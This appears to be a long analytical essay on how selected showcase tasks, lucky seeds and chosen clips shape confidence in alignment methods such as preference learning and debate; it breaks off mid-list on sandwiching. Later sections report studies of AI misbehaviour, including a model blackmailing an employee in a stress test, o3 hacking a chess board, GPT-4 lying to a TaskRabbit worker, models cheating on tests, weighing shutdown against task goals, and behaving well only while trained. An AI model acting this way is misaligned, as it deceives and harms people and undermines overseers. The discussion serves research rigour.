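Researchers have been fairly open about how they chose their tasks. OpenAI called the digits "the simplest possible visual task" and presented the backflip as easy to judge. But outsiders can't tell how many other tasks the researchers tried first. Christiano and colleagues report three new behaviours, each of which took about an hour of feedback. They could have tried a dozen at that rate, though there is no evidence that they did.

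They could also have selected a suitable task without trying any, since short clips plainly favour a somersault over a slow puzzle.

The choice of task can reverse a result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) compared four standard training algorithms on several simulated robots. On Half-Cheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037 points and TRPO averaged 1,255. On Hopper, the robot that learned the backflip, TRPO averaged 2,965 and DDPG averaged 1,632. A paper that used only one of these robots could have made either algorithm look much better than the other, depending on the robot. Henderson and colleagues say it would be unfair to report DDPG's results on Half-Cheetah alone.

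A showcase task resembles the first sites in a series of 111 trials of energy-saving measures in the United States, which covered more than 8 million people. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes how the company behind the trials tended to start in places where the measures had a large effect, which declined at later sites. The early trials were properly randomised, so their results could be right for those places but a poor guide to the rest of the country.

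### The settings and training runs

Reinforcement learning depends on chance, for example in the network's starting values and the first actions the agent tries. A number called the random seed fixes these chance events. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, reports that training an agent to hover five times with the same seed produced five identical agents. With five different seeds, the final scores varied by about 7%.

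The variation can be much larger. Henderson's team trained an agent on Half-Cheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and then averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages (p = 0.0016), even though the method was the same. The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs in half, so the result proves that chance can produce what looks like a real difference between methods, but not how often this happens.

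Researchers who run many seeds and keep the best will therefore tend to overstate their method. This was a known practice in 2017, when Henderson and colleagues wrote that it was "not uncommon" for papers to select their top runs from a larger number. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known codebases included a tool for finding the best seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Researchers can also select the best seeds without realising it. *Let's Play Again* (2019) compares choosing a seed to running many statistical tests and reporting the one that succeeded. The warning that "a single lucky seed is not evidence", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, was standard teaching by August 2026.

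Christiano and colleagues say that the only training setting they adjusted on the robot tasks was an exploration bonus, and only one robot, Swimmer, needed a different value. They reused these settings for the backflip, which left little room to tune the method to that trick. The number of backflip runs isn't well documented. They may have kept the best of several, but this is only a suspicion.

Henderson's results offer some reassurance here. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper with TRPO, one of the most stable combinations Henderson's team tested. The 95% range for its average score was only 2,854 to 3,076. However, Henderson's team used a fixed reward, and Christiano and colleagues found that training was less stable with a learned one.

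### The clips

The people who released code for preference learning described their videos as cherry-picked. OpenAI also chose its examples of the digit game selectively, but its selection made debate look worse. Readers could click through sample games in its post, and the liar won half of them. OpenAI explained in the caption that wins for the liar were "more interesting" and that the liar actually won 11.1% of games, so only readers who skipped the caption would have underestimated debate.

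Christiano and colleagues don't say how they chose the backflip footage. They may have shown a typical sequence or the best one they had.

Clips can also show that a score is misleading. In one of Henderson's tests, a simulated swimmer could score about 130 points by curling up and flailing. On a graph, this looked like a robot learning to swim, and only the video showed that it wasn't. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing the learned behaviour as well as the scores.

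### What gets published and what the field remembers

Nobody knows how many alignment methods failed on a first small task and were abandoned without being published. There is better evidence of selective publicity. For example, OpenAI's post about preference learning left out the failure on Qbert, although the paper described it. But alignment researchers have published some notable failures, including the injury filter and the physics debates. In the physics debates, the team deliberately looked for questions that would make debate fail.

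The economics paper *Publication Bias under Aggregation Frictions* (Furukawa, 2018) presents a model in which some publication bias towards positive results is best for society. The model predicts that the negative results that get published will be either precise findings of no effect or noisy but extreme findings of harm. If alignment research follows this pattern, the missing results are mostly undramatic ones, such as a method that worked a little on one task, in one or two runs, and that nobody thought worth writing up.

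Researchers also remember the backflip better than earlier demonstrations of learning from human preferences. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback in much the same way as Wilson and colleagues did in 2012. Those earlier systems handled simpler problems, such as movements with four degrees of freedom, and relied on hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making the idea work with deep learning and much more complex behaviour.

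That is a good reason to remember the 2017 paper, but probably not the only one. Preference learning later became part of products that hundreds of millions of people use, which gave writers a reason to go back to the robot. If the method had stalled, the same video would probably be obscure. Someone who judges showcase tasks by the famous ones will therefore tend to overestimate how often they lead to successful methods, and there is no list of forgotten demonstrations to check this against.

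### How much one success is worth

Suppose a viewer thinks a new method is equally likely to be general or narrow. A general method would succeed on 90% of tasks, and a narrow one on 30%. The researchers name one task in advance, and the method succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, meaning this result is three times as probable if the method is general. The odds that the method is general therefore rise from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

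Now suppose the researchers tried five tasks and showed one success without mentioning the others. The viewer has learned only that at least one of the five attempts worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the general method this is 1 − 0.1⁵, which is almost exactly 1. For the narrow method it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and the viewer should be only about 55% confident that the method is general. The same video is worth less and less as the number of hidden attempts grows:

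| Tasks tried before showing one success | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

Trying five tasks does no harm if the researchers report all of them. Four successes out of five would raise the viewer's confidence to 92%, while three out of five would lower it to 36%. If only one had worked, the method would almost certainly be narrow, but the researchers could still have shown a genuine video of that success.

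Viewers seldom know how many attempts the researchers made. If viewers consider one attempt and five attempts equally likely, the ratio is about 1.7 and the result is 63%. Researchers who can foresee which task will suit their method can bring the ratio close to 1 on their first attempt.

The calculation also assumes the tasks are independent. If they are so similar that a method succeeds on all or none of them, trying five gives a narrow method no extra chances to succeed, and the ratio stays at 3. The percentages are invented too, since nobody knows what share of tasks a general or narrow version of preference learning would have handled in 2017.

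Selection weakens the claim that a method can work at all much less. Suppose the method is useless and the robot learned to backflip by a fluke, with a chance of one in a thousand per attempt. Five hidden attempts raise the chance of at least one fluke to only about one in two hundred. A method that usually works is then about 200 times more likely than a useless one to have produced the video, compared with 900 times for a single attempt. A chosen success is therefore strong evidence that preference learning can teach a robot something nobody programmed, though it is little evidence of how many other tasks the method could handle.

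### The winner's curse

Researchers who report a score instead of a simple success face a related problem, because the best of several noisy results usually overstates how well the method works. Economists call this the winner's curse.

For example, if a method improves performance by exactly 10 points on each of five tasks, but bell-curve noise typically shifts each measurement by about 5 points, the highest of the five measurements will average about 15.8. If the researchers show that task and another team repeats the test, the second team will find an improvement of about 10 on average. The method will seem not to carry over between laboratories, although neither the method nor the task has changed. Averaging four runs on each task before choosing would halve the noise and bring the average best result down to about 12.9.

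The decline in the energy trials had a different cause. The effects were larger at the first sites, so repeating a trial there should have given much the same result. Only trials at other sites could show that the effect was smaller elsewhere. A weak result on a harder task can reflect either problem, and repeating the original demonstration is the simplest way to tell them apart.

OpenAI corrected for the winner's curse in the digit game. The liar needed only one of the nine wrong digits to succeed, and the program that chose the moves relied partly on chance, so counting the best of nine games rewarded luck as well as good lies. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the correction, the honest player's win rate was 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels, and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four.

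### When picked evidence is better than random evidence

A viewer should sometimes prefer a chosen result to a random one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, analysed a researcher who collects several results and reports only the best to an evaluator who knows how many there were. They found that, depending on the kind of noise, the evaluator can learn more from the best result than from one picked at random.

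An evaluator who knows about the selection can subtract the expected inflation. The remaining error depends on how much the best result varies from one batch to the next. With bell-curve noise, extremely high results are rare, so the best of five tends to fall within a fairly narrow range. In the example above, where the true improvement is the same every time, a single random result is typically off by 5 points. The best of five, minus the expected 5.8 points of inflation, is typically off by about 3.3. The average of all five results is more accurate still, typically off by only about 2.2.

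Selection does harm when large strokes of luck are more common. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best of five results varies about a fifth more than a single result. With Gumbel noise, an intermediate case, selection adds a constant to the result and makes no difference to an evaluator who subtracts it. Di Tillio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a student who may choose the exam questions and a shop that picks which customer reviews to display.

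This argument gives the backflip little support. A score of 25 is still stronger evidence than a score of 15, even if both are the best of five, but a video of a successful flip looks much the same whether the method barely managed it or could have done far more. In their 2017 paper, Di Tillio and colleagues studied a case with only a few possible outcomes, in which a researcher runs two experiments and reports the better one. An evaluator who needs strong evidence before accepting a treatment is worse off in this case than if the researcher had run a single experiment and reported it honestly.

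In the same model, a favourable choice of task can help an evaluator who is inclined to accept unless the news is very bad. If the treatment fails even at the site a researcher picked as most promising, the failure is especially convincing. By the same logic, the injury filter's failures were more convincing because recognising injuries had looked like an easy place to start.

These benefits depend on what the evaluator knows. Di Tillio and colleagues found that evaluators tend to do worse when they don't know how many results were hidden, though a picked result can still be better than a random one. Selection can help even an evaluator who doesn't suspect it. For example, someone strongly inclined to reject every new method will make fewer mistakes if the evidence is a little too flattering. Selection can also hurt researchers, because a demanding evaluator may discount their honestly obtained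 good results.

People don't make these corrections very well in practice. In a laboratory test of the theory, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers and others played evaluators. The researchers selected their evidence as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

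### What silence reveals

If researchers report good news whenever they have it, a missing number is also evidence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the subject with an investor who watches a company give "an impressive demonstration of its new technology" and must consider what the company left out.

In theory, the suspicion this creates can force full disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument. The firm with the best results publishes them, so the audience knows that no silent firm is the best. The second-best firm then has a reason to publish, to avoid being confused with worse ones, and the same reasoning applies to each firm below it. Only the worst firm gains nothing by publishing, and everyone can interpret its silence correctly.

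Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. This paid off because the guessers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the theoretical prediction only when players learned the true number after every round and took turns in both roles.

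Alignment researchers get feedback much more slowly than that. Years can pass between a demonstration and a harder test, so viewers have had few chances to learn what it usually means when a demonstration omits its success rate. Jin and colleagues expect the same difficulty in markets where people rarely buy, such as houses and cars.

The lack of a published success rate still doesn't show that the backflip rarely worked. An omission suggests a bad result only if readers know that the researchers had the result. If Christiano and colleagues trained the robot to do the backflip in only one run, they had no rate to withhold. The omission may also reflect reporting habits, since reinforcement learning papers at the time often gave few details about runs. The omission of Qbert from OpenAI's post is a clearer case, because the researchers knew the result and it was bad.

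### When nothing was selected

Even if researchers had chosen the backflip in advance, trained the robot a hundred times and published every clip, a success would test only the features that the small task shares with the real one. One hypothesis is that preference learning works even when a system can fool its evaluator. Another is that it works only when the evaluator can see everything that matters. Both predict the backflip equally well, since a side view of Hopper hides nothing important. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and more backflips would not help anyone choose between the two hypotheses.

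Early AI research ran into this problem with programs for "blocks worlds", simulated tabletops with a few coloured blocks and pyramids. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A person could type an instruction in ordinary English, and the program would work out which block they meant, clear anything on top of it and move it. It could also explain why it had made an earlier move. This was a real achievement, but the program had a complete description of its world, and talking about a table of blocks requires almost none of the everyday knowledge that ordinary conversation draws on.

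The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, thought that researchers were committing what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the "first step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is the first stretch of a continuous path to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill has gone up, but has no reason to expect to reach the sky by carrying on. A reviewer of Dreyfus's work agreed in The New York Review of Books that small early successes had led to overconfidence.

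Dreyfus's opponents could reply that some first steps did lead to later successes. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since learned to play it. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, but the early chess programs did lead to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with better search and much faster hardware.

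The history of language programs supports both sides. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe two schools of early AI. One used logic to manipulate symbols, and the other used statistics and took the brain as its model. SHRDLU belonged to the first school. Researchers in the second school also spent years testing neural networks on toy problems, including handwritten digits, and today's language models descend from those networks. These models can hold the open-ended conversations that SHRDLU could not, so the goal was reachable, but mostly by methods different from SHRDLU's.

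Early chess programs had already tackled a smaller version of the full problem, so more computing and better search helped a great deal. Conversation, however, contained an obstacle that the blocks world had left out. The backflip resembles chess in that training a chatbot posed the same basic difficulty, since people could recognise a good result but couldn't write a formula for it. It resembles the blocks world in that supervising work people can't check adds a difficulty that the flip never had.

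This distinction is much easier to draw in hindsight. In 1970, it was reasonable to think that everyday knowledge was just a longer list of facts like those about the blocks. Dreyfus argued on philosophical grounds that it was something different, but no experiment with blocks could have shown who was right.

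## Did the demonstrations change anyone's confidence, and why do vivid cases persuade?

Critics and defenders of early AI argued in print about how much confidence the blocks worlds justified. There is much less evidence about the backflip and the digit game. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers before and after either demonstration, so the evidence is press coverage, research plans that cite the work, and essays in which a few people later explained their views. The essays are the most informative, but their writers had worked on the methods and were recalling opinions from years earlier.

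### Press coverage and research plans

Journalists drew different conclusions from the backflip in June 2017. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) compared the robot to a "bendy lamp post" and warned that tasks such as cooking a meal would need more human feedback, which could be expensive. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told the site that the results were limited to very simple environments. He thought the method might be useful for driving, organising events, writing and technical support. Preference learning later helped chatbots with at least writing and technical support.

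In *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, Patel was less cautious, suggesting that the answer to AI straying from its purpose "might simply be for humans to engage more directly". Patel also misreported the main comparison, writing that the robot learned an elegant flip in 45 minutes but took two hours to learn an awkward one with conventional reinforcement learning. The two hours were actually the time OpenAI's researchers spent writing a reward by hand, and the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Readers could easily have concluded that human feedback makes robots learn faster.

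The announcements could support either kind of article. OpenAI opened its post by presenting the work as a step towards safe AI, and Leike and colleagues wrote of "critical first steps" towards systems that non-experts could teach. But Leike and colleagues also included a video of the Pong agent exploiting its reward.

When OpenAI announced debate in May 2018, MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* described the experiments as "extremely simple" and asked three outside researchers about the work. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University thought it was early but promising. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon found the idea interesting but suspected that it put "the cart before the horse", because systems would need a good grasp of human values before they could debate them. Iyad Rahwan of MIT expected trouble with circular arguments and with getting machines to argue in ordinary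 language.

None of their quoted remarks mentions the digit results. They were judging the idea, and at least two of their doubts concerned arguments in words, which a pixel game could not address. OpenAI's post also warned that debate would not protect a system against inputs designed to fool it or situations unlike its training, and that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts.

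The announcement attracted attention. Six days later Beth Barnes, then at the University of Cambridge, gave a seminar there on OpenAI's proposal. She later helped lead the debates about physics. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a later plan for AI systems to debate before human judges, traces that plan to the 2018 paper. But researchers can think an idea deserves years of work without being confident that it will succeed.

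DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, cites the backflip paper as one of several prototypes, but not as support for the agenda's two main assumptions. The first is that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. The researchers support the first by pointing out that most people can learn what others intend, and that machine learning copes well with vague categories such as cats and dogs. They base the second on intuition, and they warn that success is "not guaranteed".

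### What Leike and Christiano say changed their minds

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), by Jan Leike, contains the clearest statement that the 2017 results raised someone's confidence. Leike had worked on the project at DeepMind and was leading alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote it. When the project began, he thought it "reasonably likely" that the method, preference learning, wouldn't really work. He was thinking of a type of image-generating network that at first worked only on very small datasets and took many researchers years to stabilize. Preference learning also took some effort, but it worked on Atari games with feedback from real people, and the results replicated.

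Leike's reasons come from the part of the paper that had scores to check against and from later replication. He doesn't mention the backflip, the best-known part of the work. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the backflip was not what persuaded a specialist.

The other four results on Leike's list come from language models. He calls the 2020 summaries the first convincing sign that the method could handle vague goals. InstructGPT impressed him even more. He would have been "super amazed" if training had improved people's ratings as much as a fivefold increase in model size, but the improvement matched an increase of over a hundredfold. He also cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in a text, and another in which models seemed to hide fewer known flaws than he had feared.

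Leike was also optimistic because AI had moved away from systems like the backflipping robot. A few years earlier, he had expected the most capable systems to be agents trained from scratch in games, with little knowledge of human society. Language models instead already contained a great deal of knowledge about what people want. His remaining reasons were about strategy: researchers only needed to build an AI that could help with alignment research, evaluating such research should be easier than producing it, and they could measure their progress along the way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called his plan "pretty likely going to work" and again cited the relative ease of evaluation.

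Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives some evidence about other people's opinions. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He worked on preference learning partly to overcome that objection. He first considered having a program supply the feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using people straight away would be "more compelling".

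The researchers considered persuasion when they designed the experiment. Using human feedback also made it a better test, because the human-taught agent's failure on Qbert exposed a problem that feedback from a program would have missed. But Christiano doesn't say how many doubters changed their minds, or whether the backflip, the Atari scores or the later language models convinced them.

His general view of alignment hardly changed. He says that in 2015 he already expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn harmful too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more optimistic about the schedule, and after the 2017 project he hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. He now calls that estimate about 2.5 times too optimistic.

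Christiano also considers the objection that preference learning gives people a "false sense of security". He replies that anyone who meets a problem the method can fix will adopt it sooner or later, and could usually patch the problem in other ways. This reasonably answers the worry that the method hides problems, but not whether the method's early successes made people too confident. He does reject the "vague association" between progress in preference learning and progress in alignment.

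### Confidence since the arrival of capable language models

By January 2026, Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic than ever, for reasons that had little to do with showcase tasks. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) relies mainly on the company's automated audits. One AI agent tries to provoke a production model into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and another model judges the result. In these audits, the company's models became much better behaved between May and November 2025.

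Earlier that year, several companies' newer models had cheated on tests or deceived people, which worried Leike enough that he wrote an internal memo. His confidence fell and rose again within a year as evidence came in about models people were using. However, he calls the audits "very imperfect", and Anthropic was assessing its own work. His team also spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, which are close to the tasks debate was meant for, but he reports little progress on them.

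Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes other people who became more confident. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. The main reasons in the article are that models absorb human values from the text they learn from and that progress has been gradual enough for developers to correct mistakes.

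Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came closest to crediting debate when he told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected. He still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Others also combine good news with doubt. An Anthropic researcher writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that alignment is improving, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

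### Why sceptics were not reassured

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that success in aligning weak systems is little evidence about strong ones. Developers would have to align a system under safe conditions and hope that it stayed aligned under dangerous ones. Many of the problems of a superhuman system would not appear naturally in a system too weak to be dangerous.

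Yudkowsky claimed that researchers might not have time to solve alignment by trial and error, not that it was impossible. He compared the problem to the development of neural networks, which for decades used a mathematical function called the sigmoid before researchers adopted a simpler one that worked better. Alignment might also have simple, reliable solutions, but nobody knows them yet, and an early mistake with a powerful enough system could be fatal.

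Leike partly agrees. In both essays, he describes current alignment work as playing on "easy mode", since models aren't yet smarter than people. He argues that easy successes still count as evidence, because failing on easy mode would have been a reason to expect failure on hard mode.

However, a success can count for much less than a failure would have. Suppose someone gives a method a 50% chance of eventually working on superhuman systems. They think it has a 95% chance of passing an easy test if it will eventually work, and an 80% chance if it won't. A pass should raise their confidence only to 54%, while a failure should lower it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sceptic can take an early success seriously and barely change their mind.

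Researchers mainly disagree about whether they will meet the hard problems early enough to learn from them. Christiano thinks most of the sceptics' arguments apply only to systems above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. Leike expects to improve safeguards gradually as models improve. The backflip demonstration can't help decide between these views, because everyone involved would have predicted that it was safe to experiment on a one-legged robot.

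### Do vivid examples really persuade people?

Psychologists have studied how memorable examples affect people's judgment, though not in alignment researchers. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Participants who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of 99 people who judged whether a list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

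The same mistake could lead people who remember the backflip to overrate small demonstrations in general. But the experiment measured judgements of frequency, so it doesn't show that a striking video makes people more confident in the method it presents.

The evidence for that second effect is weak. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed it in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982). Many of the experiments presented similar information in more and less vivid forms, such as with or without pictures, and most of these found little or no difference in persuasion. The review compared studies one by one and did not calculate an average effect. Case histories tended to influence people more than statistics did, but Taylor and Thompson suggested this might be because people use statistics badly. They thought vividness might matter more when vivid and dull information compete for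 attention.

Traci Freling and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), which combined 61 studies comparing stories with statistics. Stories had more influence when people were emotionally involved, for example because the subject was a severe threat or their own health, but statistics had more when people were less involved. By this account, a somersaulting robot shouldn't be much more persuasive than a graph, while a story about an AI system blackmailing someone might be.

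It is unclear how far these findings apply to experts. Most participants in such research were students or members of the public, who typically read a short message once. A specialist can study the appendix, run the code and discuss the result with colleagues for months, which probably reduces the influence of a single clip. But alignment researchers often lack expertise in one another's specialities, and the people who fund or regulate AI may see only the clip. Short experiments also can't show what a whole field will remember nine years later.

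A direct test would show some researchers a result as a video and others the same result as a table, then ask both groups to predict how the method would do on a harder task.

### One failure against one success

Frightening stories are more common in demonstrations in which researchers show an AI system misbehaving. These demonstrations have a logical advantage, because a single case can refute the claim that something never happens but can't establish that a method always works. One missed injury showed that Redwood's filter was not perfectly reliable, however many sentences it had handled correctly.

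This advantage comes from the kind of claim being tested. One success is just as conclusive when the claim is only that something can be done, as with the backflip. Neither kind of case can show how often something happens, which is usually what a developer or regulator needs to know.

Researchers choose which failures to show, just as they choose which successes to show. Suppose testers try 1,000 scenarios on a model that misbehaves in one of every thousand. They have a 63% chance of finding at least one example, and they are virtually certain to find one if the model misbehaves in one of every ten. If they publish only the most striking transcript, readers can't tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

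### Scheming and the chimpanzees

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar complaint about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, take the risk seriously but argue that the experiments so far have not been rigorous enough to support strong claims either way.

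They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers in the field tended to record the most impressive moments, such as this apparent invention of a name, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

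The psychologist Herbert Terrace had also hoped to show that a chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. A single failure like this can disprove a claim that something never happens, but only if it happened as described. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full transcript isn't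 public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing comparisons, unclear theories and exaggerated language. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that a model can hide its knowledge, but an obedient model would do the same. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking, but the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and those might just have been bad chess.

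A test's cover story may make an ordinary result seem alarming. When researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, it may waver between the two instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Running both tests would help researchers distinguish reluctance to shut down from confusion about conflicting instructions.

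Summerfield and colleagues also consider the reply that anecdotes are enough when the concern is worst-case behavior. Their example is a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player might be cheating or have made an honest mistake, and only repeated observations can show which. This is a good argument about motives, but some acts are worth knowing about whatever caused them. A company would want to know that its agent had sent a blackmail message even if a badly written instruction was to blame.

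### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, had worked on four of the criticised studies. He welcomed the paper and agreed that the field should be more rigorous, but argued that the need for comparisons depends on what a study is for.

Hubinger considers comparisons essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is trivially easy to get a model to do almost anything by instructing it. To show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, one example can be enough, provided that luck could not have produced it. The third purpose is red-teaming, in which testers look for any failure in a system's safety training. A single violation is enough there because it refutes the claim that the model always follows its developer's rules.

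Hubinger puts Anthropic's blackmail experiment in this third group. A model acting as a company's assistant read emails revealing an employee's affair, and sometimes used them for blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. They said the researchers admitted this in supplementary material. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had prominently described the work as a stress test, not a picture of normal use.

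His distinction addresses much of the criticism of the experiment, since an artificial scenario can still expose a real gap in safety training. It only partly addresses the concern about how others use the result. Readers who hear only that an AI blackmailed someone are likely to take it as evidence of how models usually behave. Hubinger shares the worry about misreporting, but thinks researchers often can't predict how the public will react and don't always deserve the blame.

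The two sides disagree most about the language used to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. Hubinger thinks this comparison supports talking about beliefs and desires, as long as they are attributed to the character. Users mostly deal with one such character, the assistant, so its apparent goals matter for safety whatever is true of the underlying model.

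The blackmail experiment also led to a fix. According to Leike, Anthropic created training data aimed at this kind of misbehaviour, and its rate in Anthropic's models has been essentially zero since September 2025. This is useful progress, and it is supported by a rate rather than a single example. But success is harder to establish than failure, because a rate near zero in the scenarios Anthropic tested can't rule out blackmail in one that nobody has tried.

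## What makes a small task good evidence?

Anthropic could measure a blackmail rate because it had an artificial scenario that it could run many times and score consistently. Small tasks like this are attractive because researchers can repeat them easily, usually know the right answer, and can change one thing while keeping the rest the same.

A small task takes little time and computing power, so people can try many ideas and discard most of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train a language model out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Public benchmarks measured whether each fix worked, so an agent couldn't succeed just by convincing a person that its fix worked.

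Questions with known answers can be surprisingly hard to find, though handwritten digits seldom pose this problem. Barnes and colleagues chose physics puzzles that they thought had one clearly right answer. While writing dishonest arguments, they realised that several promising questions were vague enough to allow a reasonable case for a different answer. A judge who picks the "wrong" side of such a question may not have been fooled.

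Small tasks also make it easier to identify what went wrong. In the 2026 rerun of the digit game, the players could search every possible set of cells, so clumsy debating could not explain a bad result. When GPT-4 argued badly in 2023, it was much harder to tell how much of the problem came from debate and how much from GPT-4.

### Cotra's case for working on larger models

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted more alignment research on models that were already more capable than some of their users. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) gave the example of GPT-3, which had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it imitated a random internet user. This raised the question of how people who understood less about medicine than GPT-3 could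 get its best advice and know that they had it.

Cotra was looking for "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or telling stories, where nobody can write down a formula for success. This excludes many impressive systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human but needs no human judgement in training because a simple program can determine who won. OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summaries was a partial success by this standard. The model wrote better summaries than Reddit users did, but the paid labellers could still judge them.

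Cotra supported research on "gridworlds and games" but thought that methods developed on large models had a better chance of working on still more capable ones, because researchers would have to deal with messy details and problems that are hard to foresee. Preference learning offers some support for this, since researchers could not have learned from training a one-legged robot that hurried labellers would reward a summariser for copying whole sentences.

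One commenter on Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* said that she had undersold toy models and given little argument for why working at scale would be more valuable. The criticism is partly fair, since Cotra relies heavily on the general idea that practice should resemble the real thing. Realistic studies also tend to change many things at once, so while large models are probably better for discovering an unexpected problem, small tasks are probably better for finding its cause.

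Cotra conceded that the proposal didn't directly address the most worrying kind of failure, in which a model behaves well during training because it detects that it is being trained, then causes harm later. Cotra expected milder versions of this failure to appear first and thought it would be more useful to study them in large models than in gridworlds.

### Sandwiching

If supervisors know less than the model, they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded in training it. Cotra's solution was sandwiching, in which the model sits between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable. For translation between English and French, it would work like this:

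1. People fluent in both languages train a model with example translations and feedback. Their version sets the standard.
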